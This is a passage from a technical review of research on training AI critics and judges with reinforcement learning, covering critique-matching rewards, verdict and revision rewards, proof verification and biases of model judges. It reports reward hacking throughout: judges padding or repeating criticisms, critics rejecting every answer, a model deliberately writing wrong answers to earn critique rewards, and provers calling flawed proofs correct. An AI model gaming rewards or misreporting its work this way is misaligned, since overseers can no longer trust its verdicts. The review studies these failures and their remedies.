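Both teams turned this comparison into a reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues split each human critique into separate points, and a language model matched them one to one with the judge's reasons, so that a single vague reason couldn't count as a match for several points. The judge received a higher reward for putting the matching reasons first, and none if its verdict was wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a bonus when the F1 score for overlap in main arguments exceeded 0.5, again only if the verdict was right.

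The judges learned to exploit these rewards. In an early version, Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, and the judge produced too many criticisms in order to match the human ones. When they used F1 instead, the judge eventually began to repeat the same criticism, so they told the grading model to check for repetition first. *Sphinx* (2026), which trains a model for code review, has a similar problem because longer reviews tend to satisfy more items on its checklist. It lowers the reward according to how the review's length compares with a reference. The length modifier in CriticGPT's search works in the opposite direction because that critic wrote too little.

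Rewarding judges for their reasons as well as their verdicts also improved the verdicts. The average accuracy of Wang, Liu and colleagues' larger judge on two benchmarks rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a smaller gain across seven benchmarks, from an average of 61.6% without the reward for critiques to 63.4% with it (the paper prints 64.8% for the second average, which does not match its seven results).

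### EnGRICH

Most collections of human preferences contain verdicts but no critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the reward for a critique when there was no human critique to compare it with. *EnGRICH*, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, goes further and predicts the points themselves. Its training data consisted of 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of them with a human critique.

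EnGRICH adds two helper models during training. The first reads a question and two answers and writes a checklist of one to five key points that a good critique should make. It learns from checklists that a large language model extracted from the human critiques. The second compares the judge's critique with the checklist and labels each point MATCH, MISSING or INCORRECT. The judge works without either helper after training.

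If m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the score for the critique is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose the checklist for the egg answer has three points, covering the boiling point, the cooking time and the padding. A critique that makes the first two points but omits the padding scores 4/5 = 0.80. If it instead describes the opening as concise, it scores 4/6 = 0.67, because a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

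But the formula counts only the points on the list. If the first critique also claimed that egg white cannot set below 100 °C, its score would still be 0.80. So the score does not directly discourage hallucinated flaws or nitpicks, as a precision figure for the whole critique would. Li and colleagues' tests suggest that this did not lead the judge to add many superfluous claims. Its critiques were about as long as those of rival methods, and they agreed better with human critiques on a measure that counts such claims.

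The judge writes eight assessments of each pair. An assessment with the wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, and one with the right verdict gets 1 plus half its Keypoint-F1. The judge learns from differences between the eight rewards, so it learns nothing when all eight verdicts are wrong and every reward is 0. In that case, EnGRICH gives the judge one of its failed assessments and the labelled checklist, but not the right verdict, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, EnGRICH replaces the failed assessment with the new one and trains the judge as if it had written the new one without help.

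The first helper also continues to learn. On pairs without a human critique, it receives a higher reward when its checklist scores critiques that led to the right verdict higher than those that led to the wrong one.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on two open models. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks of how well the judge picks the better answer:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
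|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' method | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH gains about three percentage points over training on verdicts alone. The two older methods gain almost nothing in this comparison, though their own papers report larger gains. Wang, Liu and colleagues' method needs a human critique for every pair, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. Researchers may also tune a competing method less carefully than its inventors did. Still, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the size of the gains these papers report for their own methods.

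Li and colleagues also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time, using the larger model. Without the reward for critiques, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 68.2%, and the share of right verdicts with an unreliable critique rose from 17% to 26%. Accuracy fell further, to 66.7%, when the first helper stopped learning after its initial training on human critiques. This was slightly below the accuracy from training on verdicts alone, so the human critiques were not enough by themselves to improve the verdicts, and the checklists had to adapt to the rest of the data. Still, in tests with the smaller model, both accuracy and the quality of the critiques improved as the number of human critiques rose from zero to 12,000.

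All of these measures use the human critique as the standard. A critique is "unreliable" if its main arguments overlap too little with the human one, even if they are valid. The best models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested reproduced only about 40% of the human reasons, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall was error and how much was legitimate disagreement about what mattered.

Ryu and colleagues partly avoid this problem in PaperCritic, which criticises a single document instead of comparing two. They trained it on reviews that scientists had written for the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its reward depends on whether its criticisms cover the points that human reviewers made, whether they are sound, and whether they are substantive. A valid objection that no reviewer raised can therefore still earn reward. However, a model has to decide whether such an objection is valid without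 a human critique to compare it with, and GPT-5 mini agreed with Wang, Wang and colleagues' labels only 49% of the time on that task.

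## Training by reinforcement learning on errors that can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right by comparing the final result with a known one or by running the code on test cases. Developers can use these checks to train critics without human critiques. The checks do not apply to the critique itself, because it is prose, so the reward has to depend on something connected with it, such as its verdict on the answer or the quality of the revised answer. Critics have learned to earn most of these kinds of reward without finding flaws.

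In the formulas, R(y) is 1 if the answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Rewarding the verdict

The simplest method makes the critic end each critique with a verdict, such as "true" or "false", and rewards only that:

verdict reward = 1 if the verdict agrees with R(y), otherwise 0.

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train critics for mathematics, with a method called Mirror-Critique. Their starting models could not write critiques and sometimes repeated the instructions instead. They therefore had a small general-purpose model write practice critiques after showing it the correct solution, and kept the critiques that reached the right verdict. They trained the critic to imitate these before starting reinforcement learning.

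In one run, about 75% of the answers in the training data were wrong, and the critic soon labeled nearly every answer false. A critic that always says "false" gets an average reward of 0.75 on such data, which is more than a critic gets by evaluating each answer and being right 70% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, always saying "false" gets an average of only 0.5, and the problem did not recur.

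Milder imbalances also bias a critic. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, work this out for a share p of right answers in the training data. If the critic recognises right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, its average reward is proportional to

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Over a short stretch of training, a gain in b mostly comes with an equal loss in a. This exchange raises the critic's average reward whenever p is below 1/2. In the reported training, p rose from about 0.1 to 0.45, so the critic always had an incentive to reject more answers. Two remedies were tested. Giving larger rewards for verdicts on the rarer kind of answer raised average verdict accuracy from 74.9% to 77.4%, and choosing one right and one wrong answer to each question raised it to 78.6%.

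A developer can also bias the critic on purpose. Suppose the critic gets a reward of 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for approving a right one. It then does best to reject any answer whose chance of being wrong exceeds 3/7, or 43%. When Yang, Wang and colleagues used these values, the answers the critic approved were more often right, but it also rejected more right answers.

Balanced data does not prevent lucky verdicts, which are right for bad reasons. Judges that compare two answers also produce them. Yang, Guo and colleagues checked two small samples of their practice critiques by hand. Every critique had the right verdict, but the content was accurate in only 80% of one sample and 77% of the other. In one published example, a championship has 16 football teams, and at least two of any three teams must have played each other. The critique rightly rejects the answer of 65 games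 and gives 56. But it describes the task as avoiding any three teams that have all played one another, when the task is to avoid any three teams among which no two have played each other.

The trained critic was still useful for choosing among answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question, had the critic judge each one 16 times, and weighted each answer's vote by how often the critic approved it. Accuracy rose from 55.7% with a simple majority vote to 58.2% for a small answering model, and from 61.8% to 63.0% for a larger one. These gains are modest for 256 critiques per question, but weighting votes with the critic from before reinforcement learning gave lower accuracies of 55.5% and 62.2%.

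### A critic for misread tables

A response can reach the right final answer despite containing factual errors. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked answers to questions about tables for values that did not match the table and for omissions of values that the question required. One model, for example, listed every row of a table except the one for 23 October. The open model Qwen3-8B made such errors in 14% of its responses to one set of questions, and 47% of those faulty responses still reached the right answer. On a task where the only possible answers were true and false, 66% of the faulty responses did.

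Checking the final answer therefore could not provide the training labels, so Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled each segment of a response. When the researchers also gave it the correct answer to the question, its labels were about 93% accurate on manual inspection. Such labels are a weaker standard than a test that a program can run, because the critic may learn the labelling model's mistakes.

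Training a critic with four billion parameters took two stages:

1. In the supervised stage, the critic imitated Claude's judgements on 2,000 segments. Without this stage, reinforcement learning led to malformed output, such as repeated markers around the judgement.
2. In the reinforcement stage, the critic judged 5,712 segments in its own words and got a reward for each correct label.

With training, the critic's F1 rose from 69.5% to 78.2% on 3,600 segments from three answering models. Half of these segments contained an error, so a critic that flagged every segment would have scored 66.7%. The untrained critic did barely better than that, and the trained one still made many mistakes.

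The team also trained a critic on errors that a program had inserted into the text using fixed rules. The critic improved on material similar to its training data but got worse on financial tables and on responses from a different kind of answering model, probably because it had learned the peculiarities of the inserted errors.

The critic trained on natural errors could help models larger than itself. Whenever it flagged a segment, the answering model rewrote that segment, up to eight times. For the weakest of the three answering models, this cut the share of responses with errors from 46% to 31% on the main set of questions and raised accuracy from 49.5% to 54.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the error rate fell from 14% to 10%, and accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

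### Rewarding the revision

A verdict does not help anyone fix an answer. A second kind of reward therefore depends on what happens after the critique. The answering model reads the critique and writes a revised answer y′, and the critic receives

usefulness reward = R(y′).

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for code, under the name CTRL, in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic, a version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote an analysis of a program, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. A second copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, which stayed unchanged during training, wrote and revised the programs. The training data contained 18,820 programming problems with tests.

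In the first stage, the model received a program and its test results and wrote a critique based on the results. The researchers then removed the results from the training text, so the critic had to learn to write such critiques from the program alone.

In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and the answering model made one revision for each. Training used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which made a critique more probable if its revision did better than the group's average and less probable if it did worse. Xie and colleagues had also tried PPO, the algorithm behind CriticGPT, but training was unstable because the second network PPO needs to estimate how good each critique is gave estimates that were too noisy.

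The results on a set of difficult competition problems were:

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong program made right | Right program made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| After the supervised stage | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The last two columns give shares of all programs. The supervised critic repaired more programs than the untrained one, but it also broke more. Reinforcement learning helped mainly by preventing the critic from breaking programs. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.2% of programs passed.

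The critic also raised the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model it had not trained with, from 20.6% to 23.0% on these problems. But on a second set of problems, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model (35.4%) than with those from the trained one (33.4%).

A critique can earn the usefulness reward without identifying the flaw, as long as the revised program works. The critique may have misdescribed the bug and the answering model may have solved the problem afresh. When a program failed completely, the hints in the first stage encouraged the critic to suggest starting again. Programs revised with the trained critic were less similar to the originals than those revised with the untrained one (similarity scores of 0.31 and 0.48). Xie and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to recommend major changes where they are needed. But advice to rewrite a program does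 little to help a person decide whether to trust it.

### Helpful critics with poor judgement

The usefulness reward improved CTRL's verdicts only slightly. Supervised training raised their F1, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61.2% to 68.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.1%.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied this weakness in mathematics. They compared three rewards based on the revision:

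| Answer before and after revision | R(y′) | R(y′) − R(y) | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, becomes wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, becomes right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards are nearly equivalent. The original answer is fixed before the critic writes anything, so subtracting R(y) never changes which of two critiques of that answer scores higher. Critics trained on either reward became too conservative, learning to leave right answers alone but hardly improving at getting wrong ones fixed. This earns reward easily when most answers are already right, as they were on the school problems in this experiment.

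The correction reward had the opposite effect. Spoiling a right answer lowers the critic's reward by only 0.2, whereas repairing a wrong one adds 1, so the critic is rewarded more on average for demanding changes even when the answer is probably right. The critics fixed more wrong answers but put more right ones at risk. Under each of the three rewards, they got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

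Critique-RL adds the verdict reward back in. In its first stage, the critic trains on verdicts alone. In the second, it receives

R(y′) + 0.2 × verdict reward,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that came out of the first stage. With a three-billion-parameter model, the results on a set of competition problems were:

| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
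| None | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised training only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Xi and colleagues produced the CTRL figures themselves by applying that method to mathematics. The second stage alone achieves most of the improvement over CTRL, so rewarding verdicts at all seems to matter more than rewarding them first. Although the verdicts were much better than CTRL's, the answering model got only 2.5 percentage points more answers right, which suggests that many of the errors the critic detected were still too hard for that model to fix.

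In another test, the researchers told the system which answers were wrong, so the critic only had to give advice. Revisions were still more accurate with Critique-RL than with the other critics. Learning to judge answers apparently improved the advice too, although Saunders and colleagues found, for summaries, that a model can detect a flaw without being able to explain it.

### Self-generated critiques

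Checks on answers can also select training examples for plain supervised learning. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, used them to let a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, produce its own critique data. When it criticised mathematical solutions unaided, it often approved wrong steps, which the paper calls rubber-stamping. Their method, SCRIT, makes the task easier while the data is being written:

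1. Seven models solve a large collection of problems, and the researchers keep those with at least one right and one wrong solution.
2. The critic studies a correct solution to the problem. It then goes through a different solution step by step, stops at the first error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected solution.
3. The same model checks the corrected solution, and the critique enters the training data only if the model finds no error in it.
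4. The model trains on the surviving critiques without seeing the reference solutions.

About half of the 665,000 critiques passed the check. The pass rate was 92% on simple school problems and 27% on olympiad problems. The check removed critiques that approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. But the model that did the checking was the same one that tended to approve solutions uncritically, so some bad critiques probably got through.

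Training raised the model's correction rate on deliberately wrong solutions from 39.7% to 50.0%. Its F1 score on tests that also required it to locate the first error rose from 37.8% to 45.0%. The gain was much smaller, from 61.7% to 62.9%, when the model criticised its own solutions, the case that matters most if a model is to supervise itself.

Tang and colleagues also had the model plant errors in correct solutions, as contractors had done for CriticGPT. As the amount of this data grew, the model got worse at correcting solutions, ending at 49.0%, compared with 58.3% for SCRIT. It kept planting the same simple errors, such as arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. This result and the experience with tables give reason to doubt that planting errors automatically can easily replace the contractors.

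### Rewarding honest reasons

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than numerical answers, because there is often no final result to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for proofs, which they call a verifier. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier wrote an analysis of the problems it found and gave its own score s′. If s is the mathematicians' score, its reward was

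score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the analysis followed the required format. A verifier that gave every proof 0.5 would always get at least half the maximum. More seriously, it could get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw.

*Meta-verification* closes this loophole. Experts graded the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to do the same. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward is

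score reward × meta-verification grade.

For a proof with two fatal gaps, whose correct score is 0, the rules work out as follows:

| Analysis | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verification grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both gaps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds one gap, misses the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds one gap, invents another | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only invents a gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
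| Finds nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Meta-verification penalises hallucinated flaws but not missed ones. Under its instructions, an analysis that reports no errors counts as reasonable even when the proof contains obvious ones. Only the score reward penalises a missed flaw, and only if the flaw would have changed the score. The training therefore does not reward a verifier for listing a second fatal gap after finding the first.

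With meta-verification, the average grade of the verifier's analyses on proofs set aside for testing rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were still as accurate as before. The figures may overstate the improvement, because the grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier was trained to get high grades from it.

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on a model's opinion. They trained models to criticise their own work within the reasoning trace, and a general model such as GPT-4o scored the traces from 0 to 10. The scoring instructions put truthfulness first, followed by qualities such as proposing a correction and locating the error. For a seven-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 61.7% to 65.1%. The paper also reports that reflection became more effective, but it measures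 this by the share of reflection keywords that occur in correct responses. That share tends to rise whenever a model gets more answers right, even if its self-criticism is no better.

### The loop between verifier and prover

Shao and colleagues used their verifier to train a *prover*, a model that writes proofs and gets the verifier's score as its reward. At first, the prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. The researchers therefore had it write an assessment after each proof and changed its reward to

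0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment reward.

The reward for the prover's self-assessment has the same form as the verifier's reward. A prover that reports a fatal flaw in its proof gets a total reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets 0. If the proof has minor errors, the prover gets 0.62 for assessing it accurately and at most 0.50 for calling it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix errors before answering.

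As the prover improves, its errors become harder to spot, and its new proofs can serve as training material for the verifier. They first need scores, which the system assigns in three steps:

1. The verifier writes many separate analyses of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines each analysis that reports a problem several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a valid problem, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

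Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier sometimes misses. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 independent ones have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, all the analyses miss it, the proof gets a perfect score, and the next verifier learns to approve such proofs. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

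The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, and improved the proofs over up to 16 rounds. The results are good evidence that the verifier's criticism can guide a search for correct proofs. They do not measure its recall, because a search can succeed even if the verifier misses many flaws in the proofs it rejects.

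### Training one model to answer and to criticise

The final DeepSeekMath-V2 model both writes and checks proofs. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on both tasks together is better than training on only one. Their model answers each question several times. One right and one wrong answer are saved, and the model later criticises saved answers. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0.7 for a right verdict on a saved one.

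They compared this with training on one task alone, using a seven-billion-parameter model and five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 41.6% | – |
| Critiques only | 48.3% | 73.8% |
| Answers only | 56.7% | – |
| Both | 59.3% | 78.6% |

Training the model to criticise also improved its answers, but much less than training it to answer did. *Critique-Coder* (2025) found the same pattern in programming. Training on a mixture of both tasks beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.4 percentage points on a coding benchmark, while training on critiques alone did worse than ordinary training. However, Yang, Wang and colleagues report that the model learns more slowly with their joint training method.

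When training rewarded only critiques but the model still wrote the answers, it learned to write wrong answers, which is easy, and earn the reward for calling them wrong. Joint training removes this advantage because the model loses the reward for answering correctly. For training on critiques alone, a fixed set of answers worked better than answers the model wrote itself.

To reduce the reward for lucky verdicts, the researchers also added a second reward that depends on the revision. If the revised answer is right, the critique earns a further 0.7 if its verdict on the original was "wrong" and 0.1 if its verdict was "right". This improved both answers and verdicts. One weakness of the formula is that when the original answer is right, a false alarm still earns 0.7 if the answering model ignores it and gives a right answer again, while approving the original earns up to 0.8.

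### What the rewards leave untrained

For the egg answer, a verdict reward is the same whether the critic explains the physics or just outputs "false". A usefulness reward requires the critique to lead to a better answer about the cooking time, but it can do this by giving the right advice without mentioning the boiling point. Neither reward increases when the critic objects to the padded opening. A nitpick about Fahrenheit brings no penalty as long as the revised advice is right.

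Meta-verification would discourage the false claim about egg white, but it would still pass a true nitpick or a critique that omitted one of the two real errors. The table critic is an exception because it can earn a reward for finding an error in a response whose final answer is correct. But it is rewarded only for judging whether a segment contains an error, so it does not have to give the correct value.

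Critics originally served human readers, but in CTRL and Critique-RL an answering model reads the critique. That model may be able to use a vague hint or recognise a false alarm where a person could not. None of the rewards favours critiques that give evidence a rater can check quickly or that put the most serious flaw first. The rewards also require answers known to be correct or incorrect, at least at the start. Essays and advice can rarely be classified this way, so critics for open-ended writing need a different source of reward.

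## Training critics for style and open-ended writing

A love poem or a research report can succeed in many ways, and it can be fluent but incomplete, or well researched but badly organised. A program can check a few requirements, such as a maximum number of lines, but not whether the tone suits the reader, the argument is easy to follow or the text is longer than it needs to be. For these qualities, the critic's reward has to come from people's judgments or from a model used in their place, which has biases of its own.

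### Votes and preferences instead of an answer key

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Shepherd, an early seven-billion-parameter critic from Meta, partly on discussions from Stack Exchange and Reddit. They treated posts as questions, the comments below them as answers, and the replies to those comments as critiques. They identified critical replies by keywords such as "wrong", or by whether the answer's author later edited the answer. A reply that pointed out an error also needed more votes than the answer. Selecting critiques by votes requires no answer key, but votes only show that readers found a criticism convincing.

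Shepherd's training data also included 1,317 examples from professional reviewers, who saw a correct answer next to the one they criticised. The reviewers' remarks about redundancy were removed because they seemed unhelpful, so Shepherd could not learn to criticise padding from these examples. Human judges rated its critiques about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the rating scale depended mainly on whether a critique correctly called the answer right or wrong, so the result is little evidence of how well Shepherd critiques style.

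People's choices between whole answers are much more plentiful than critiques. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used such choices to filter critiques that a model had written itself. Their method, Critic-RM, has four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the preferred answer has the higher average score.
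3. The same model either merges the critiques of each answer into summaries or rates them and keeps the best two.
4. The model learns to write the remaining critiques and to predict a reward from an answer together with its critique.

The last step minimises

λ × critique error + (1 − λ) × reward error.

The weight λ is 1 during the first pass through the data and falls from 1 to 0.1 during the second, so the model learns to write critiques first and to score answers later. Writing comes first because it improves with repeated practice on varied critiques, whereas reward models tend to overfit after one pass.

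Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM improved accuracy by 3.7 to 7.3%, a range that combines relative gains over two baselines. The first baseline, an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, picked the better answer 86.4% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark. The two versions of Critic-RM did so 89.6% and 90.5% of the time, which are relative gains of 3.7% and 4.7%. The larger gains are over the second baseline, Llama 3.1 405B used as a judge without special training.

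Most of Critic-RM's improvement came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 98.0% or 97.5% in ordinary chat, and rose from 74.5% to 77.0% or 79.6% in difficult chat. These results are therefore better evidence that critiques help reward models in general than that they help with style.

### Three rewards for a writing critic

In August 2026, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues compared ways of rewarding a critic for creative writing and research reports. The critic and the answering model both started as Qwen3-8B. For each text, the critic wrote four critiques, and the answering model made a revision from each. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, acted as judge and supplied one of three rewards:

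- **Critique quality.** The judge sees the original text and the critique. It rates the critique on six criteria, including whether it is specific and whether it puts the most important problem first.
- **Better revision.** The judge sees the original and the revision but not the critique. The reward is 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse.
- **Joint score.** The judge sees all three texts. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the criticised aspect improves, and whether everything still fits the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. The paper calls this TAISCORE.

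Suppose a critic's only suggestion is that the egg answer should give the temperature in Fahrenheit, but the answering model also deletes the padded opening while revising. The second reward would credit the critic for this additional improvement, which the critic did not suggest. The joint score is meant to prevent this.

The first reward has a different weakness, which is that good advice may be too difficult for the answering model to follow. In one example, a user wanted a martial-arts story revised. An eight-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the answering model largely did so. A larger critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the dialogue together. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the answering model adopted only parts of it. Across 1,000 writing tasks,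 switching to a larger critic improved the revisions by at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Giving the same critique to a larger answering model improved them by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

The table gives scores out of 100 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a model grades. The original texts scored 72.33. The last column gives the answering model's scores when it wrote without a critic, after training to prefer the successful revisions.

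| Source of the critique | Revised text | New text after training |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, just a second attempt | 73.30 | – |
| The same general advice for every text | 73.34 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, without further training | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Critic trained on better revision | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critic trained on joint score | 75.11 | 75.96 |
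| Joint score, alternating training | – | 76.72 |

The joint score worked best, and it also beat the other two rewards on the study's five further measures. With it, the revised texts gained 2.78 points, but a second attempt with general advice gained about one point without any specific criticism. The content of the critiques mattered, since the gain fell to 0.55 points when the researchers gave each text a critique meant for a different one.

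After training, the joint score led the better-revision reward by only 0.33 points. The reported margins of error are smaller than that, but they come from generating texts three times with the same trained model, so they do not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the critic and the answering model in turn over three rounds, with the same total amount of data, so that the critic would adapt as the answering model improved. This added 0.76 points, but the cause is uncertain. Alternating training also gives the answering model fresh examples based on its own latest writing, which might have helped even if the critic had stayed the same.

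Three students compared texts for 50 of the tasks without knowing which model had written them. For 35 tasks, the majority preferred the joint-score model's text to that of the model trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques, and for 7 they preferred the latter. They preferred alternating training to a single stage by 36 tasks to 5. They did not compare the three rewards, so the ranking of the rewards rests only on automatic scores.

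A critic trained this way is fitted to a particular answering model. When Kim and colleagues took critics trained for two smaller models and used them with Qwen3-8B, the gains were 2.29 and 2.75 points, compared with 3.63 for the critic trained for Qwen3-8B. Fitting the critic to the answering model is a drawback for human oversight, because a rater may want to know about a deep structural problem that the model cannot fix, but the joint score does little to reward the critic for mentioning it.

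### Feedback for human writers

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics to advise story writers, with a reward based only on the critique. Three small models predicted how human raters would answer three questions: whether the critique addresses the story's biggest problem, whether it is specific to that story, and whether following it would improve the story. The reward was the average of the three predictions. The models were trained on 1,920 pieces of human-rated feedback.

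Five people with experience in writing or editing then rated critiques from 1 to 5. For overall constructiveness, the critic scored 3.55 before training and 3.69 afterwards. A version trained only on the third question scored 4.01, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.19. Rewarding the critique alone can produce feedback that people find more constructive. Nobody revised the stories, so the study does not show whether the advice would improve them.

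Averaged over three collections of stories, the predicted score for addressing the biggest problem rose from 0.67 to 0.87 out of 1 during training with all three rewards, but the human rating for the same quality only went from 4.23 to 4.24. The critic had apparently learned to get higher predicted scores without getting better at choosing what to criticise. None of the three predicted scores directly measures whether a reported problem exists, although critiques with very low overall ratings became rarer.

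### The evaluators' own taste

When a model supplies the reward for training a critic, the critic can learn to recommend what that model prefers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured these preferences by having five models from 2024 and 2025 judge pairs of answers. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) and the other was plain prose. In other pairs, one answer was nearly three times as long but added no facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

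| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

To check whether formatting simply makes text easier to read, two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The difference is large, but the human sample is tiny. The model judges also considered more than length, since all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter answer was a cut-off version of it.

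Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether such preferences can outweigh quality. They took pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, and had a model rewrite them so that the worse answer was longer or more attractively formatted. Across 18 judges, between 11 and 74% of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong when length was changed, and between 12 and 62% when formatting was. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge, did worst on both. Its small size may partly explain this, but the result shows that training a model to judge does not guarantee that it will ignore length and formatting.

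Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem either. Two of the reward models were both right about 83% of the time on the original pairs, but over all the biases tested, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%.

Judges also favour writing that resembles their own. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) points out that using a different model as judge does not solve this, because a judge tends to prefer text with familiar patterns, whoever wrote it.

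These biases could teach a critic to recommend headings for a text that reads well without them. The joint score offers limited protection, because the same judge decides whether plain prose is a weakness. Kim and colleagues checked their judge against Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed on 78% of the comparisons in which both had a preference. This agreement makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one model, but both models may be biased toward the same kinds of writing.

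### Reducing the bias

Asking a judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict helps somewhat. In Soumik's tests, it lowered the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. No method he tried reduced the preference for length in every model.

Training can address the bias more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on extra examples in which the worse answer had the length or formatting that judges tend to favor, so relying on those features led to wrong verdicts. They report that this reduced the biases and largely preserved accuracy.

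Better preference data may also help. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, a reward model from the Skywork series. However, in Zhou and colleagues' harder test, making the worse answer longer still overturned 12 to 22% of three Skywork models' correct verdicts, so whether a judge appears biased depends on how hard the test is.

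### Can a critique of style be correct?

Stahl and colleagues accept much of the objection that there is no correct critique of style, only the critic's taste. They note that a story's most serious problem depends on what its author intended, and that a critic trained on the consensus of a few raters could discourage dialect, unusual styles and storytelling from other cultures.

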